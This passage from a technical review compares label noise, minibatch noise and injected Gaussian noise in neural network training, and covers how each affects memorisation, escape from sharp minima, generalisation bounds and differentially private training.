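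They simulated this with 200 training examples, patches of 2,000 dimensions and a flip probability of 10%. Plain gradient descent reached a training loss near zero but did poorly on the test. With label noise, the training loss oscillated around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily. The 2,000 dimensions are far fewer than n², which is 40,000 here, so the effect seems to extend beyond the theorem's conditions. They also trained a larger image network, VGG-16, on part of CIFAR-10 after adding noise to the fine detail of the pictures. Label noise improved test accuracy at every level of picture noise, and the improvement was larger for noisier pictures.

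Label noise is the clearest case in which noise during training stops a network from memorising, and the effect depends on the noise entering through the labels. A flipped label produces the largest gradient on the examples the network is most sure of, and that gradient reduces its confidence in them. By contrast, Gaussian noise added to the gradient has the same size whatever the network has memorised.

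## Injected noise compared with minibatch noise

Minibatch noise, like label noise, depends on what the network has learned. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* attributes minibatch noise's reputation as a regulariser to three comparisons: minibatch training generalises better than full gradient descent, small batches better than large ones, and minibatch noise better than isotropic noise of the same size. If the third comparison is right, results about minibatch noise don't apply to injected Gaussian noise.

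Minibatch noise comes from differences between the gradients of individual training examples. For a batch of b examples drawn with replacement, the noise in the gradient has covariance

(1/b) × [average of gᵢgᵢᵀ − ∇L∇Lᵀ]

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i. The noise is strong in directions where the examples disagree and zero in directions that affect none of them. It also vanishes when every example's gradient is zero, so a minibatch run that starts at an exact fit stays there for ever, as HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Shape Matters*, point out. Injected isotropic noise has covariance σ²I everywhere, whatever the network has learned.

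### How fast noise raises the loss

Suppose a run starts at a minimum. Let Σ be the covariance that the noise adds to the parameters per unit of training time, which is 1/η steps. For injected isotropic noise, Σ = ησ²I. The gradient is negligible at first, so after time t the parameters have covariance tΣ. On a quadratic with Hessian H, the average rise in loss is

½ E[(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*)] = ½ Tr(H × tΣ) = (t/2) Tr(HΣ)

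If vᵢ is the noise variance along the eigenvector with curvature λᵢ, then Tr(HΣ) is the sum of the products λᵢvᵢ. Zhu and colleagues use this sum to measure how efficiently noise drives a run out of a minimum. They compare noises with the same total variance, Tr Σ, so any difference in the measure comes from how that variance is distributed across directions.

As the parameters move away from the minimum, the gradient pulls them back. In continuous time, the loss rises by ¼vᵢ(1 − e^(−2λᵢt)) in each direction. This approaches ¼vᵢ at any positive curvature, so noise of a given variance raises the loss faster in a steeper direction, but to the same final level.

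The difference in speed can be very large. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, and its loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other 9,999. Suppose also that Tr Σ is 1 and η is 0.001, so 1,000 steps make one unit of time.

| Noise | Variance in the steep direction | Tr(HΣ) | Rise in loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.000075 |
| Covariance proportional to the Hessian | 0.99 | 99 | 0.25 |
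| Only in the steep direction | 1 | 100 | 0.25 |

Isotropic noise puts 99.99% of its variance into nearly flat directions, where it hardly changes the loss. It would need 10,000 times the total variance to match the other kinds of noise in the steep direction. With that much variance, the parameters would be about 100 away from their starting point after 1,000 steps, and the nearly flat directions would have added another 0.5 to the loss. That contribution would eventually approach 2,500.

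The argument of Zhu and colleagues gives a general lower bound on the advantage over isotropic noise. For D parameters and a largest curvature of λ₁, it is

aDλ₁²/(Tr H)²

where a measures how well the noise lines up with the steepest direction, and equals 1 when its covariance is proportional to the Hessian. In the example, the bound is about 9,800. The advantage is therefore largest in networks with many parameters and few steep directions.

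A fast rise in loss doesn't necessarily mean an escape, though. On an exact quadratic, the loss can rise but there is no other minimum to escape to. By Kramers' law, the time to leave a minimum under weak isotropic noise depends mainly on the height of the barrier, which Tr(HΣ) doesn't include. The criterion also doesn't indicate whether the next minimum generalises better, which only experiments can show.

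### Starting from a network that fits random labels

Zhu and colleagues first tried a loss with two parameters and two equally low minima. The sharp one has curvatures of about 20 and 200, and the flat one has a curvature of about 2 in both directions. They started at the sharp minimum and ran each method 100 times for 500 steps, with the same total noise. Runs with noise along the steepest direction reached the flat minimum most often. Runs with noise shaped like the Hessian or the minibatch covariance also reached it far more often than runs with isotropic noise.

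Giving each parameter independent noise with the same variance as its minibatch noise worked poorly. The steep direction runs diagonally between the two parameter axes, so noise can concentrate on it only if the two parameters move together.

Zhu and colleagues' main experiment tests memorisation more directly. The training set had 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images with correct labels and 200 with random ones. They trained a small convolutional network with 11,330 parameters by full gradient descent for 3,000 steps, until it fitted all 1,200 labels with a training loss near zero. They then continued training from this point with different kinds of noise, at a learning rate of 0.07.

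| Noise after the first 3,000 steps | Result |
|---|---|
| None | stayed |
| Isotropic, with the best noise level found | stayed |
| Isotropic, with the same total size as minibatch noise | stayed |
| Independent for each parameter, with the variances of minibatch noise | stayed |
| Minibatches of 20 images | escaped |
| Gaussian, in the 20 main directions of minibatch noise | escaped |
| Gaussian, in the 20 steepest directions of the loss | escaped |
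| Gaussian, in the single steepest direction | escaped |

The runs that escaped did so within 50 steps and reached flatter minima with higher test accuracy. Three of the four successful noises were injected Gaussian noise, so injected noise can work, but it has to act in the right directions.

For constant isotropic noise, Zhu and colleagues tried standard deviations of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. None improved generalisation, and they used 0.001 in the comparison. These values apply to the step itself, outside the learning rate, so 0.001 corresponds to a noise scale σ of about 0.014. A rough calculation shows why no level may work:

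| Standard deviation per step | β | Loss added by 140 curved directions | Random drift over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 5 | 340 |
| 0.01 | 1,400 | 0.05 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 140,000 | 0.0005 | 3.4 |

The table counts 140 directions because the 140th largest curvature was about 1% of the largest. The last column ignores the gradient, which makes little difference in the nearly flat directions. At a noise level of 0.001, the run would take about 100 million steps to cross a one-dimensional barrier of only 0.0001 between curvatures of 1 and −1. At 0.01, the temperature is 100 times higher, but the parameters also drift ten times as far. The search changed the noise level by factors of ten, so a level between 0.001 and 0.01 might have done slightly better.

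Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows that shaped noise moved the network from a memorising solution to a better one. The measures they plotted don't separate the 200 random labels from the 1,000 correct ones, so they don't show how many wrong labels the network stopped fitting.

Ordinary training also differs from this test in having noise from the first step. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* questions whether escape from minima explains much in practice, because loss and accuracy don't jump after an ordinary run reaches a minimum. Minibatch noise may instead steer a run early on, so that it never enters the minimum that full gradient descent finds.

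Zhu and colleagues also trained VGG-11, an image network with 9.75 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 and on 25,000 images of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They left out weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and data augmentation, any of which could have obscured the effect of the noise. All methods used a learning rate of 0.05, chosen because it gave full gradient descent its best test accuracy. Even so, neither tuned isotropic noise nor independent noise for each parameter matched the test accuracy of minibatch training.

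### How closely minibatch noise follows the curvature

Minibatch noise can be efficient in this sense only if it is strong in steep directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that the noise's covariance is nearly proportional to the Hessian near a good solution. At a minimum of the loss, the full gradient is zero, so the covariance is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ divided by b. For cross-entropy loss, this average equals the Hessian if the network's probabilities match the true probabilities of the labels.

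They also prove a weaker relation that doesn't need this match, for two-class networks with one hidden layer and fixed output weights. If the network's output stays between −K and K, the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ and the Hessian agree to within a factor of e^K in every direction. This relation is loose for a network that is confident about its training labels, since an output of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3% and e^5 is about 148.

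*On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) reports that the proportionality between noise covariance and curvature does not hold in trained networks. The labels in a training set are fixed, so a network could match their probabilities only by giving each label a probability of exactly 1, which requires infinite weights. The ratio of covariance to curvature also depends on the scale of the loss, because multiplying the loss by 10 makes the curvatures 10 times larger but the noise covariance 100 times larger.

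In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the noise variance in a direction depends on the average of the squared curvatures of individual examples, whereas the Hessian contains the average of the curvatures themselves. They checked the relation between noise variance and curvature in single fully connected layers of trained networks, along up to 1,000 of the directions with the highest curvature. The noise variance closely followed a power of the curvature. The exponent was about 1 for squared error and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy. With an exponent of 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature has about 630 times the noise variance. In a network with several hidden layers, the exponent was lower in the layers closer to the output.

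The higher exponent for cross-entropy seems to come from a few examples whose loss curves unusually sharply. The loss on each example curves mainly in one direction, and under cross-entropy this direction tends to line up with the directions in which the average loss curves most when the example's curvature is large. When Zhang and colleagues gave every example the same main curvature, the exponent fell towards 1.

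Squaring the curvatures also matters for memorised examples. If one example out of 50,000 has a curvature of 1,000 in a direction where the others have none, the average curvature in that direction is 0.02, but the average squared curvature is 1,000²/50,000 = 20. In a direction where every example has a curvature of 1, both averages are 1. By this formula, minibatch noise would be 20 times stronger in the memorised direction, even though the average curvature there is 50 times smaller.

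This calculation is only suggestive, because the measurements covered the steepest directions, whereas the theory relies on small differences between similar examples of the same class. But it describes a way minibatch noise could disturb memories that doesn't depend on sharp minima. Isotropic noise is equally strong in every direction.

### Gaussian noise with the right covariance

Minibatch noise generally isn't Gaussian, and its unusual distribution might be why it helps generalisation. Jingfeng Wu and colleagues tested this in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* by replacing minibatch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance.

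Computing that covariance directly isn't feasible for a large network, since 10 million parameters would give a matrix with 100 trillion entries. Wu and colleagues avoid it by giving each training example a random weight at every step and taking the gradient of the reweighted loss. If the weight of example i is

1/n + zᵢ/√(bn), with zᵢ from N(0, 1)

then the average gradient is the full gradient, and the noise has covariance (1/b) × the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ. This differs from the minibatch covariance only by the term ∇L∇Lᵀ/b, which is small near a minimum. Subtracting the mean of the zᵢ removes the difference.

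With 1,000 examples and noise that imitates batches of 20, the weights have a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of about 0.007. Many weights are therefore negative, and a negative weight makes the step raise the loss on that example. As with label noise, the network sometimes trains against its own labels. Unlike a flipped label, a negative weight has little effect on an example that the network fits confidently, because that example's gradient is already small.

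Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small convolutional network with 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images, VGG-11 with 25,000 SVHN images, and ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. In all three, the Gaussian version generalised as well as minibatch training and converged faster. Randomly including or leaving out each example, with the same variance, also worked, as did using Gaussian weights on a random subset of the examples. When they added this noise to large-batch training of ResNet-18 with the usual regularisers, the network matched the accuracy of small-batch training.

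The noise can be independent across examples without losing its effect, but noise that was independent across parameters did much worse in experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Combining the gradients of individual examples keeps the noise within the directions that affect those examples. With 1,200 examples and 11,330 parameters, these directions span at most 1,200 dimensions. Isotropic noise puts at least 89% of its variance outside them, where it moves the parameters at random without affecting the fit to any training example.

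For linear regression, Wu and colleagues prove that the error bound depends on the covariance of the noise but not on its distribution. *Improved generalization by noise enhancement* (2020) suggests that the distribution may matter. It found that strengthening minibatch noise improved generalisation, but that using smaller batches to do so also made the noise less Gaussian, which seemed to hurt. Neither result gives a reason to prefer non-Gaussian noise.

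### Noise that vanishes at simple solutions

HaoChen and colleagues distinguish two ways noise can affect which minimum a run reaches. It can push the run out of sharp regions, and it can make the run drift towards places where the noise is weaker. Isotropic Gaussian noise is equally strong everywhere, so it can have only the first effect.

The second effect appears even with one parameter. Suppose each step multiplies v by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average of v over many runs doesn't change, but one step of each kind multiplies v by 0.99 in total. After 1,000 steps, v has typically shrunk to about 0.7% of its starting value. The steps shrink along with v, so v tends to stay near zero. Noise of fixed size wouldn't have this effect.

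HaoChen and colleagues analyse this in the same kind of regression that Orvieto and colleagues used, in which the parameters vⱼ are squared. There are far more parameters than training examples, and only r of the true coefficients are nonzero. At each step, the algorithm picks one example and randomly raises or lowers its label by δ. The resulting noise in vⱼ is proportional to vⱼ, so it shrinks unnecessary parameters towards zero, while fitting the data keeps the useful ones in place.

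They prove that this method recovers the true parameters to any desired accuracy with at least 90% probability, even when all d parameters start at a large value τ. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it needs r² examples, label noise δ of at least τ²d², and a learning rate that falls in stages. With 100 parameters that start at 1, τ²d² is 10,000, while the labels are typically of size √r, so the theorem requires far more label noise than anyone would use in practice. Without noise, gradient descent from such a start fits the training data with a dense solution that generalises poorly.

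Their second theorem concerns isotropic noise when all the true coefficients are zero. If there are at most a third as many examples as parameters, then with a probability of at least 90% over the training data, the Gibbs distribution doesn't exist at any temperature, because the integral of exp(−βL), which must be finite, is infinite.

A model with two parameters and one training example shows why. If the input is (1, −1) and the target is 0, the loss is ¼(v₁² − v₂²)². Every point on the line v₁ = v₂ fits the example perfectly, including points far from the correct answer of zero. At v₁ = v₂ = r, the width of the low-loss valley is proportional to 1/r, so its area up to that point grows like log r, without limit.

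With n examples and d parameters, the valley of perfect fits has d − n dimensions and narrows in n directions, so the total weight at distance r is proportional to r^(d−2n−1). For 100 parameters and 33 examples, the exponent is 33, and doubling the distance increases the weight about 9 billion times. Isotropic noise therefore tends to move the parameters outwards, as in the widening valley, and here that leads to large, wrong solutions.

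Weight decay would make the integral finite, so the theorem doesn't rule out isotropic noise combined with weight decay. The theorem also describes the long run; a short run with weak noise would behave much like plain gradient descent. But in a simulation with 100 parameters, HaoChen and colleagues found that isotropic noise made the parameters diverge after enough steps. Label noise and minibatch noise led to better solutions than isotropic noise at its best setting.

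They found a similar ranking in a deep network, VGG-19, trained on CIFAR-100 with large batches. Gaussian noise with a tuned variance improved the validation error by around 2%, whereas label noise improved it by around 15% and matched small-batch training. Gaussian noise can therefore help, but here it replaced only a small part of the effect of minibatch noise.

### When the bad minimum is deeper and broader

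Noise that pushes training towards flatter minima helps only if those minima generalise better. In *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025) built a two-parameter problem in which flatter minima may not generalise better. They started with 30 functions, each with a minimum at (7, 7) and a second minimum, or sometimes a maximum, at one of eight other points.

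A training set consists of 30 functions drawn from these with replacement, and the training loss is their average. The test loss is the average over the whole population. When a sample happens to repeat some functions and leave out others, the training loss can have a deep minimum that is mostly due to the sampling. In one training set, the false minimum at (7, 1) was deeper and broader than the true one at (7, 7).

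Lan and colleagues compared minibatch training with full gradient descent, with and without added Gaussian noise. Each method ran for 200 steps from 100 starting points on each of ten training sets. Minibatch training had an average test loss of 5.33, compared with about 11 and 14 for the other two methods. Even on the training set where the false minimum was deeper and broader, minibatch training converged to the true one.

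Minibatch gradient descent settled at (7, 7) because every function has a minimum there, so their gradients are all small nearby and minibatch noise is weak. Around the false minimum, the gradients vary more from function to function, and the stronger noise makes it harder for the run to settle. Full gradient descent uses only the average of these gradients, so this variation doesn't affect it.

With isotropic noise, the Gibbs distribution favours basins with lower loss and larger volume. In such a case the false minimum has both, so running longer or changing the temperature wouldn't help. The two-parameter problem shows that broad minima can fit accidents of the training data, but it can't show how common such minima are in neural networks.

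Lan and colleagues also derive an approximation for the expected generalisation gap:

½ Tr(H × V)

where V measures how far the final parameters move, on average, when someone replaces one training example. The formula resembles Tr(HΣ), but V describes changes in the data rather than noise during training. A gap is small when the solution hardly depends on any one example, or depends on it only in flat directions. The derivation assumes that training ends with a small gradient and that replacing an example changes the result only slightly.

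Part of their bound on this gap depends on how much gradients vary between examples. Minibatch training tends to reduce this variation, so they tried adding penalties on it to the loss. In sparse regression with 40 examples and 100 inputs, the best test loss with two such penalties together was 14% lower than with one. A version that needs less computation lowered the average test loss of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, but training took about 2.2 times as long. With a strong penalty and a high learning rate, it could also increase the test loss.

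### Generalising without noise

If minibatch noise helps by reducing disagreement between gradients, a penalty might replace the noise. According to Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Geiping and colleagues (2021) found that full gradient descent matched the performance of minibatch training once the loss included a term that penalises large batch gradients.

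A short calculation connects this penalty to the variation between examples. The average squared length of a minibatch gradient is

‖∇L‖² + Tr(minibatch covariance)

Suppose two examples have gradients of 1 and −1. The full gradient is zero, so plain gradient descent stops. A batch of one example has a gradient of length 1, so a penalty on large batch gradients still pushes the parameters towards a point where both gradients are small. The penalty therefore favours solutions where the examples have similar gradients.

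For injected isotropic noise, the corresponding average is ‖∇L‖² + dσ². The second term is the same for all parameter values, so it can't favour one perfect fit over another. Geiping and colleagues' result is strong evidence that good generalisation doesn't require randomness, but it doesn't make isotropic noise a better substitute for minibatch noise, because their penalty keeps information about individual examples that isotropic noise lacks.

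Corlouer and colleagues also cite evidence that minibatch noise makes little difference in some settings. Vyas and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks and transformers on fresh examples at every step and found that switching from high to low noise during training led to the same solution as using low noise throughout. Paquette and colleagues (2022) proved a related result for convex quadratic losses with many parameters. These results matter less for memorisation, since a network that sees each example only once has little opportunity to fit it.

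Corlouer and colleagues study deep linear networks, which multiply an input by several weight matrices in a row. Such a network can represent only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear. They follow the strength w of each independent component of the target. In a two-layer network without noise, a component with target strength s grows according to

dw/dt = 2(s − w)w

Starting from w = 0.001, a component of strength 4 is half learned after 1.04 units of time, and one of strength 1 after 3.45. The network therefore learns the strong components first, with long pauses between components if the initial weights are small.

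Minibatch noise didn't change this order, but the network took longer to learn each component. The noise in a component peaks before the network has fully learned it and then fades to zero. If the labels contain no noise, training ends at the same solution as gradient descent. The exact analysis assumes that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target, but experiments without these assumptions gave qualitatively similar results.

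HaoChen and colleagues found a large benefit in a case with fewer examples than parameters. Many wrong solutions then fit the training set perfectly, so the noise can influence which solution the run reaches. But with unlimited fresh examples, a wrong solution keeps producing errors, and the gradient alone can correct it.

Isotropic Langevin noise can also undo some of the simplicity that deep linear networks acquire in training. Corlouer and colleagues cite Wang and Jacot's (2023) result that minibatch noise doesn't let a network jump from a lower rank to a higher one, where rank is the number of independent components in a weight matrix. Langevin noise can restore components that the network has lost, because it keeps moving the weights in directions that the training examples no longer affect.

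## How noise limits dependence on the training data

Isotropic noise did worse than minibatch noise in most comparisons of where training ends up. But regardless of flatness, it makes the final weights partly random, which limits how much they can reveal about the training set, and so about any one example in it.

### The effect of one example on one step

Suppose two training sets of N examples are identical, except that the first contains the mislabelled dog and the second has another photograph in its place. From the same starting weights, one step of noisy gradient descent gives a Gaussian distribution of weights for either set. The two distributions have the same spread but different centres. If the two photographs have gradients g and g′, the centres are η‖g − g′‖/N apart, while the noise has a standard deviation of ησ in every direction. The ratio of the two is

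μ = ‖g − g′‖/(Nσ)

The probability of any outcome then differs between the two training sets by at most 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With ‖g − g′‖ = 10, N = 50,000 and σ = 0.01, μ is 0.02 and the limit is 0.008. Training on the mislabelled dog for one step can therefore raise the probability that the network classifies it as a cat by at most 0.8 percentage points.

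The limit weakens over many steps. If the gradients never differ by more than 10, μ grows in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, μ is 2 and the limit is 0.68.

Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017) base one of their analyses in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning* on uniform stability, the largest amount by which replacing one training example can change the expected loss on any input. The expected generalisation gap can't exceed this amount.

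Training without noise can be very unstable. If a run passes close to the ridge between two basins, replacing one photograph may shift the ridge slightly and send the run to a completely different minimum. Mou and colleagues call this "fence-sitting". With noise, a run near the ridge can end in either basin, and replacing the photograph changes the probabilities only a little. The ridge can shift in almost any direction, so isotropic noise, which is equally strong in every direction, is well suited to limiting this effect, although it is inefficient at escaping sharp minima.

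### Bounds that grow during training

Mou and colleagues bound the gap by a quantity of order

(1/N) × (k₀ + L√(βt))

where L is the greatest length that any example's gradient can have, and t is the sum of the learning rates after the first k₀ steps. Those are the steps before the learning rate falls below 1/(βL²). For β = 50,000 and L = 10, that threshold is 0.0000002. At ordinary learning rates every step counts towards k₀, so after 50,000 steps on 50,000 examples the bound reaches 1, leaving out constants, and gives no information.

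With weight decay, they prove a second bound in which each step's contribution decays exponentially as training continues. This bound also uses the lengths of the gradients computed during training instead of L, but it shrinks as 1/√N rather than 1/N.

Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, keep the faster rate and also use the actual gradients. For an error rate and full gradient descent, their bound on the expected gap becomes

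(2/(Nσ)) × √(G₁ + G₂ + … + G_T)

where Gₜ is the average squared length of the individual examples' gradients at step t. With N = 50,000, σ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the bound is 0.04 if the gradients have a typical length of 1, and 0.4 if they have a typical length of 10. It hardly grows late in training, when the network fits its examples and their gradients are small. Li and colleagues found that the sum was much larger for random labels than for true ones, so the bound can distinguish memorising from learning a pattern.

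They also derive a bound that stops growing with time, but for a loss between 0 and 1 it contains the factor e^(4β), which alone exceeds 50,000 once β passes 2.7. Raginsky and colleagues' bound is useful only once the run is close to the Gibbs distribution, and getting that close can take exponentially long.

Another approach measures how much information the weights contain about the training set. Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, gives the standard result. For an error rate, the expected gap is at most

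√(I/(2N))

where I is the mutual information between the weights and the training set, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A network that fits 50,000 random ten-class labels has a gap of about 0.9, so its weights must hold at least 81,000 nats about its training set.

Without noise, the mutual information I between the training data and the learned weights can be infinite, because exact real numbers can store unlimited information. Injecting noise makes I finite and easier to bound. Partohaghighi notes that the noise also changes the training run and may make it less successful.

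### A bound that depends on the temperature

Harel and colleagues found a bound for Langevin dynamics that doesn't grow with training time, the number of parameters or the size of the gradients. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the distribution of the weights can move from where it started. KL(p‖q) is the average of ln(p/q) under p. It is zero when p and q are the same, and large when p concentrates where q has little probability.

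Let p₀ be the distribution of the weights at initialisation, pₜ their distribution at time t, and p∞ their long-run distribution. With suitable regularisation, p∞ is a Gibbs distribution weighted by p₀, with density p₀exp(−βL)/Z, where Z is a constant.

1. The divergence from p∞ can't grow. Applying the same random update to two distributions never makes them easier to tell apart, and the update leaves p∞ unchanged. Therefore KL(pₜ‖p∞) ≤ KL(p₀‖p∞). Harel and colleagues relate this to the second law of thermodynamics. It holds from the start, even if the run never comes near p∞.

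2. This limits the divergence from p₀. Let L₀ and Lₜ be the expected training losses at the start and at time t. Substituting the density of p∞ into the definition of the divergence gives

   KL(pₜ‖p∞) = KL(pₜ‖p₀) + βLₜ + ln Z

   KL(p₀‖p∞) = βL₀ + ln Z

The left side of the first line is at most the left side of the second. The unknown ln Z cancels, leaving KL(pₜ‖p₀) ≤ β(L₀ − Lₜ). Since the loss can't be negative, the divergence is at most βL₀.

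3. A small divergence from p₀ means a small gap. Because p₀ doesn't depend on the data, a standard theorem (a PAC-Bayes bound) applies. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the expected gap is at most √((KL(pₜ‖p₀) + ln(1/δ))/(2N)).

Together, these steps give

expected gap ≤ √((βL₀ + ln(1/δ))/(2N))

A two-class network that assigns each class a probability of one half has a cross-entropy loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. With L₀ = 0.69, N = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound takes these values:

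| β | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 600 | 0.06 |
| 6,000 | 0.19 |
| 60,000 | 0.59 |
| 600,000 | above 1, so no information |

The bound limits memorisation. If the labels are random, any two-class network has a test error of 50%, so at β = 6,000 its expected training error stays above about 31%, however long it trains. Dropping ln(1/δ) gives a bound on the gap averaged over training sets. This averaged gap equals the average memorisation score, which is therefore also at most 0.19. An average of 0.19 would still allow the network to memorise almost a fifth of its labels completely.

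*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) finds that a bound for the whole run can be improved from order √(β/N) to order β/N. Ignoring constants, this lowers the bound from 0.32 to 0.1 when β = N/10.

### What the proof requires

Harel and colleagues assume an infinitely small learning rate and a training loss with continuous second derivatives. The paper's experiments use ReLU networks, whose loss doesn't meet the second assumption. With a finite learning rate, the long-run distribution changes, and its exact form is usually unknown. *Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations* notes that for practical algorithms it is often unclear whether a long-run distribution exists.

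The regularisation also has to match the initial weights. If the weights start from a Gaussian with variance 1/λ, training must include weight decay of strength λ/β. If they start uniformly distributed in a box, training must keep them inside it. For a layer of width 256, standard initialisation makes λ about 256, so at β = 60,000 the decay strength is only about 0.004. Harel and colleagues found that decay this weak had no significant effect over practical training times. The theorem still requires it, because without any restriction on the weights, a large enough network would probably fit random labels eventually.

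A small mismatch can make the bound useless for a large network. If the decay corresponds to a variance twice that of the initial weights, the divergence between the two Gaussians adds 0.097 per parameter to βL₀. For a million parameters this adds about 97,000, which on its own raises the bound to 0.9 for N = 60,000. Only mismatched parameters add to the bound, so weakening the decay in one small layer raises it much less.

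### Whether training still works

The bound is useful only if β is smaller than about N, but noise that strong can prevent the model from fitting the training data well. At β = 60,000, noise in a million curved directions would add about 8 to the training loss. Harel and colleagues show that linear regression can avoid this problem when β is much larger than the number of parameters and much smaller than N. With 100 parameters and β = 2,000, for example, the noise adds only 0.025 to the loss.

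*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) proves that the training loss of a sufficiently wide network falls exponentially to a floor that depends on β. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the width must be at least N² for one hidden layer and N³ for deeper networks, where N is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, that means a million units in the single hidden layer, or a billion in each layer of a deeper network.

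Their theorem requires β to be at least of order N, and they explain why no result this general could do without that condition. If noise with β much smaller than N always allowed a low training loss, it would allow one even on random labels. But at that temperature the generalisation bound keeps test error close to training error, so the network would have to predict random labels it has never seen, which is impossible. Strong isotropic noise can therefore prevent memorisation and still allow a good fit only when the labels follow a pattern the network can learn.

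In the experiments, the training loss levelled off at a value proportional to 1/β, as predicted. Even at the strongest noise tested, β = 10N, the generalisation bound exceeds 1 for any initial loss above 0.2.

Harel and colleagues tested stronger noise on real data. They divided the MNIST digits into two groups and trained a network with four hidden layers to tell the groups apart. They used a learning rate of 0.01. At that rate, with N = 60,000 examples, β = N corresponds to a noise scale of about 0.06.

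| β | Training error | Test error | Gap | Bound on the gap (δ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03N | 10.7% | 11.6% | 0.9 points | 10 points |
| 0.15N | 5.0% | 4.9% | about 0 | 23 points |
| 0.4N | 2.8% | 3.6% | 0.8 points | 38 points |
| N | 1.6% | 2.8% | 1.2 points | 60 points |
| 2N | 0.9% | 2.6% | 1.7 points | 85 points |
| No noise | 0.01% | 2.3% | 2.3 points | no information |

The gap between training and test error narrowed as the noise got stronger, because the noise raised the training error towards the test error. Test error was lowest without noise. The bound on the gap was also very loose, at about 50 times the actual gap when β = N.

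On Fashion-MNIST, again with two classes, test error was 6.75% both at β = N and without noise, while training error was 5.3% with noise and 2.5% without. For images of house numbers, test error stayed between 3.4% and 3.7% as β rose from 0.4N to 2N, while training error fell from 1.8% to 0.9%. In these cases noise narrowed the gap between training and test error but hardly changed test error.

The clearest benefit came on an artificial task, where the label depends on whether the number of ones at three unknown positions in a 70-bit string is odd or even. Networks with β of N² or more overfitted, while those with β between 1.5N and 12N generalised better. A network can fit these labels by memorising the strings or by finding the three positions, so preventing memorisation can lower test error.

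Harel and colleagues caution that their bound doesn't imply that stronger noise lowers test error. They suggest that when a task can't be learned, noise helps by keeping the training error high, so a practitioner isn't misled by a good fit.

### What clipping adds

The temperature bound limits the average memorisation score but not the score of any one example. Differentially private training is designed to limit the effect of every example. Each step of the standard method works as follows.

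1. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch separately.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a limit C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to each coordinate of the sum. The number z is the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by the batch size b and take the step.

The noise scale, as defined for the average gradient, is σ = zC/b.

Noise without clipping can't give such a guarantee, because it hides an example only if that example's gradient is short enough. If the noise added to the sum has a standard deviation of 1, including an ordinary photograph with a gradient of length 1 changes the probability of any outcome by at most 0.38. If the mislabelled dog has a gradient of length 100, the limit is practically 1, and the step can reveal almost with certainty whether the dog was in the batch. Noise a hundred times stronger would hide the dog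 but would also overwhelm the gradients of the ordinary photographs. Clipping gradients to a length of at most 1 lowers the limit for the dog to 0.38 without increasing the noise.

Clipping also hinders memorisation, which depends on unusual gradients. A label that contradicts the general pattern tends to produce a large gradient until the network has memorised it, and clipping limits how far each such gradient can move the weights. Without noise, though, the network can still memorise the label through many small steps in the same direction.

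### From privacy to the memorisation score

Training is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for every possible outcome and every training example,

P(outcome with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. Here ε is the privacy budget, not a noise draw, and smaller values give more protection. The δ in this definition is usually tiny.

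A limit on the memorisation score follows directly. Let p and q be the two probabilities that the score compares, p with the example in training and q without it. Ignoring δ, privacy requires both p ≤ e^ε q and 1 − q ≤ e^ε(1 − p). The score p − q is largest when both are equalities, which happens at

q = 1/(e^ε + 1) and p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1)

so the score is at most

(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) prove in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that some private algorithm reaches this limit. With δ included, the limit becomes δ + (1 − δ)tanh(ε/2).

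| ε | Highest possible memorisation score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.987 |
| 8 | 0.999 |

A privacy budget of ε = 5 or 8 gives almost no guarantee against memorising a label. The guarantee is even weaker if an example appears several times. For two copies at ε = 1, doubling ε gives a limit on memorisation of 0.76, while the exact calculation by Che and colleagues gives 0.63.

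Yet the same budget can give strong protection against extraction, in which someone recovers private text by prompting the model. Suppose a phone number has seven unpredictable digits, so a guess has a 1 in 10 million chance of being right. If the number appears once in the training data, training with ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001 raises that chance to at most e⁵ × 0.0000001 + 0.00001, or about 1 in 40,000. A class label is much easier to guess to begin with, so the same bound allows an attacker to guess it with near certainty.

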